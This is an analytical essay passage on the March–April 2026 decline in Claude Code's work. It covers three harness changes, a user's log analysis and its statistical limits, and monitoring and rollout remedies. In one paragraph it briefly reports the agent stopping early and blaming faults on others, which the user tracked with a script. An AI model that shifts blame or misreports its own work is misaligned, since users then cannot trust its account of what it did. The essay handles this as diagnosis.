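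A company could combine the two methods with little extra work. Before making a new approval setting the default, it could turn the setting on for a randomly chosen half of its users for two months, survey a sample from both halves, and plant a few harmless test requests that an attentive user should refuse. Comparing how often each half refused them would show how the setting affects attention, and the survey could show whether trust had also changed.

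## A documented case: the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that its work had got worse, and on 23 April Anthropic confirmed that it had. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the harness, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Customers who call the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. The case is unusually well documented because, before then, one heavy user had published an analysis of two months of logs and a member of the Claude Code team had publicly disputed it.

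### Three changes in seven weeks

When Anthropic released the model Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code ran it at "high" effort by default. The effort setting controls how long the model reasons, and longer reasoning usually produces better results. For some users, though, the model reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to "medium" effort, which had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits in the company's tests. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company changed it back to high.

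On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to reduce the processing needed to resume an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so that the model can see why it made each edit. The servers also cache recent context so that they don't have to process it again for the next request, but they delete the cache when a session goes idle. After an hour's idleness they would have to process the whole context again anyway, so Claude Code was supposed to remove the old reasoning once, at that point. Because of a bug, it kept removing reasoning at every later turn, leaving only the latest block. The agent had less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits so fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

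On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot, and added a length limit to the system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the limit on 20 April.

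| Dates | Lower default effort | Idle-session bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | yes | | |
| 26 March – 6 April | yes | yes | |
| 7–9 April | | yes | |
| 10–15 April | | | |
| 16–19 April | | | yes |

The overlap made it hard to learn from the repairs. Anthropic restored the effort setting on 7 April, but someone who often resumed old sessions still had a forgetful agent the next day and could reasonably have concluded that effort had never been the problem.

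### One user's logs

In early April, a programmer with the GitHub name benvanik published *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), an analysis of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.6 did the analysis and wrote the text. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* also links her to the GitHub complaint.

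The main result is a drop in the number of files the agent read per edit, from 6.6 between 30 January and 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same time, the share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Both measures suit monitoring because anyone can compute them from the tool calls without judging the code.

The baseline is weak, though. The 6.2% represents 72 edits, so the whole good period contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the bad one. The ratio also fell from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 6.3 a week later, within the period that was supposed to show normal behaviour. Earlier logs might have shown which figure was typical, but the user had lost most of the logs from January.

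The mix of work also changed. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one system. In early March the user ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects. By then 26% of requests came from subagents, helpers that the main agent starts for part of a task. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent edits it, the analysis may count that as an edit without reading. Computing the ratio separately for each project, and for sessions with and without subagents, would have shown how much of the fall came from these changes.

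After incidents in which the agent stopped early or blamed a fault on someone else, the user wrote a script to catch this behaviour. The script went off 173 times after 8 March and never before, but this striking contrast probably means very little, because the script may not have existed earlier. The analysis itself counts six occasions before 8 March on which the user had to correct the agent for dodging responsibility.

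Even so, I doubt that the share of unread edits rose from 6% to 34% by chance. Either the agent's behaviour or the work it was given had changed a great deal.

### What the change was, and what caused it

The analysis linked the decline to a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning. From 5 March, Claude Code hid the model's reasoning in a growing share of sessions, and by 12 March it did so in all of them. According to the analysis, Anthropic had cut the amount of reasoning and was now concealing the cut.

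Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied on 6 April that hiding the reasoning affected only the interface. The logs support this claim. The analysis estimates the typical length of a block of reasoning from the signatures attached to the blocks, which are available even when the text is hidden. The estimate fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 once all reasoning was hidden. Reads per edit had also dropped to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before any reasoning was hidden.

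The analysis also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Its evidence was that the ratio of typical signature length between the best and worst hours of the day had risen from 2.6 to 8.8. But the higher figure depends on two early-morning hours with only 13 and 50 blocks of reasoning, and excluding those hours brings the ratio back to 2.6.

Cherny named two changes that did affect reasoning: the lower default effort and adaptive thinking. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, was introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. That date fits the logs much better, since reads per edit nearly halved in the following week. However, the new model arrived at the same time, so the date alone can't show whether the model or adaptive thinking caused the drop.

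Later that day, Cherny examined five transcripts from a user whose sessions were already at high effort. The agent had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, while its turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. The user did so and soon reported similar failures, but another user said that turning it off made a huge difference.

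A week later, the explanation had changed again. On 13 April, bcherny (2026) wrote in a comment about unexpected token use that the team had ruled out adaptive thinking, other harness faults, and faults in the model or servers. On 23 April, Anthropic blamed the harness and said the idle-session bug had probably caused the token use as well. Cherny may have meant that no fault remained after the 10 April fix, but he didn't say so.

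The dates in the logs don't align closely with Anthropic's three causes, although InfoQ finds that the symptoms do. Most of the fall in reads per edit came before the first of the three changes. The idle-session bug overlaps with only the last week of the logs, which end on 1 April, and the length limit came two weeks after the logs end. The user also said, in the thread under bcherny's reply, that the poor results persisted with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking off. So the users were right that Claude Code had got worse, but Anthropic's report doesn't explain the change this user measured in February.

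A score that moves away from its baseline is enough to detect a change, but finding the cause takes an experiment. Cherny's reply listed settings that would have let the user run one. The logs average about 110 session files a day, so if the user had turned adaptive thinking off in a randomly chosen half of sessions, a week would have given about 385 sessions in each group. That is enough to detect a difference of roughly ten percentage points in a yes-or-no score, such as whether the user had to interrupt. New projects and busy servers would have affected both groups equally.

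Most of the rise in the user's interruptions came after most of the fall in the agent's reads per edit. Interruptions rose from 0.9 per 1,000 tool calls in the good period to 1.9 in the next three weeks, then 5.9, then 11.4 at the end of March. The user may have taken a few weeks to lose trust in the agent, or a second problem may have begun in March. The logs aren't enough to tell which.

### Why Anthropic missed the faults at first

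Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A raw count of complaints is a poor measure of a growing product's quality, because more users make more complaints even if nothing gets worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites an estimate of 20 million monthly users for the Claude app by the end of February, with faster growth in March. The company would therefore have needed to track complaints per session.

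Some complaints must also have had other causes. In the same Hacker News thread, people described similar failures with Claude models in other companies' harnesses, which none of the three changes could have affected. Independent measurements were little help. According to Nolan, the head of the security firm TrustedSec reported a 47% drop in code quality, but the article doesn't explain how his team combined defects, security problems and completed tasks into one number. The article also cites a test in which Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1, but that test compares two models and shows almost no difference.

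Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the problems at first, partly because many of them used a different build of Claude Code than customers did. An internal-only experiment with message queues also made the idle-session bug harder to reproduce.

The bug also affected only resumed sessions, and an average over all sessions dilutes such a fault. If a share s of sessions is affected and their success rate falls by d, the overall rate falls by

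s × d

A 20-point fall in 10% of sessions therefore lowers the overall success rate by two points. The number of sessions needed to detect a fault grows with the square of this dilution. Suppose sessions normally succeed 58% of the time and the operator knows that rate exactly. The operator needs about 47 affected sessions for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 38%. For the same chance of detecting the fault in the overall average, which drops only to 56%, the operator needs about 4,800 sessions.

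These percentages are invented, because Anthropic hasn't published the size of the affected group. Anthropic calls resumed sessions a corner case, but some people normally work that way. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had 11 idle sessions open when he read Anthropic's report. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) estimates that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. If half of a user's sessions are affected, a 20-point fall in those sessions lowers that user's average by ten points, so the user can be certain of a decline that barely shows in the company's average.

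### What could have caught each fault

Anthropic lowered the effort setting deliberately, told users about it in the program, and had measured the resulting loss in performance. It misjudged how much users would mind, which a benchmark can't measure. A trial could have measured this by giving a random half of users medium effort and comparing how often each half undid the agent's work or raised the effort setting.

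An outsider who didn't know about the change could have noticed it within days from the number of reasoning tokens per request. Showing that the work was worse would have taken longer. Marginlab's tracker ran 50 tasks a day, or 1,700 over the 34 days. That was enough to detect a fall of about 3.4 percentage points, if the tracker used the default setting and had a reliable baseline from before 4 March. In early April, one commenter noted that the tracker still showed normal performance. The loss on its tasks may have been too small to detect.

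A benchmark that starts fresh sessions couldn't detect the idle-session bug, but a probe that resumed an old session could have found it on the first day. The probe could leave a session idle for just over an hour, send several more messages and count the blocks of reasoning in each request, without measuring the quality of the work. With the intended design, the count drops once and then grows again, while with the bug it stays at one. Because the correct result is known exactly, one failed run would justify an investigation.

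Cache misses were another early sign. A session resumed after an idle hour should miss the cache once, but the bug caused misses on request after request. A chart of only resumed sessions would probably have shown a jump in misses within hours of the release. A chart of all sessions would have shown a smaller jump, partly hidden by misses from ordinary idleness.

The length limit was the hardest to detect from outside because it lasted only four days. If the 3% drop means three percentage points, from 58% to 55%, a test with 50 independent tasks a day needs about 2,130 runs, or six weeks, for an 80% chance of detecting it. If it means 3% of the success rate, or 1.7 points, the test needs about four months. Repeating a fixed set of tasks reduces noise, but under the assumptions used earlier for Marginlab's tasks, a three-point drop would still take about 16 days to detect. The limit also took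 effect the day Opus 4.7 came out, so there were no earlier scores for that model to compare with.

Anthropic could test the limit much faster by running the same model on the same tasks with and without that line of the prompt. About 4,300 independent runs of each version would be enough to detect a three-point difference, and a company can do them in parallel before release. This comparison also identifies the cause, since only one line differs.

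However, running many evaluations makes a false alarm more likely, just as daily testing does, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it ran or how uncertain the 3% is. The drop is more convincing because the same evaluation showed it for both models. With 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one would give a false alarm for both models would be only about 5%.

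In all three cases, a probe of the model itself, such as log probability tracking, should have shown no change, which would have suggested that the problem was in the harness. By contrast, Willison recorded that a faulty update to Anthropic's servers in August 2025 degraded some Opus 4.1 requests for 56.5 hours, which a probe of the model might have detected directly.

### The promised remedies

Anthropic promises gradual rollouts for any change that might make the agent less capable, with a waiting period before full release. This is its strongest remedy, because releasing a change to randomly chosen users first lets the company both detect a fault and trace it to the change. Suppose 5% of users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. The company would need about 5,000 sessions from the 5% group to detect the two-point overall fall in the invented example. If it looks at resumed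 sessions separately, it needs only about 50 of them, which the group would produce in about 500 sessions. Claude Code is so widely used that this should take very little time.

The promise depends on someone recognising which changes are risky. Anthropic saw the idle-session change as an efficiency improvement, so its engineers might not have put it through the slower process. Gradually rolling out every change to the model's input would avoid that judgement, but it would slow down a team that releases often. A rollout also needs a metric that would reflect the harm. If Anthropic had judged the length limit by how quickly the agent finished, the new version might have looked better.

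Anthropic promises to run a broad set of evaluations on every model for each system prompt change, and to keep testing individual lines. These tests would probably have stopped the length limit, since the same kind of test eventually found the problem. They would not have found the idle-session bug unless some of them resumed old sessions, and Anthropic's report doesn't mention adding any that do.

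More staff will use the exact public build. This should expose faults that internal versions hide, but I doubt it would have been enough to catch the idle-session bug, which the display change mostly hid in the public version too. Employees also can't use the public build while they try new features, which, as Willison notes, Claude Code's developers release to Anthropic's staff first.

Anthropic is also improving its automated code review. Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty code changes and the related code, while Opus 4.6 missed it. This is encouraging, but the reviewers already knew which changes contained a bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sound changes Opus 4.7 would have flagged.

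None of these remedies alerts users to a problem while it is happening. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident, not only an explanation weeks later. Anthropic has opened an account on X to explain its product decisions, but it could only have explained the idle-session bug there after finding it. If Anthropic published every change to the default settings and system prompt, along with daily scores for new and resumed sessions, users could check whether their problems coincided with a change, though the company would also have to publish some false alarms.
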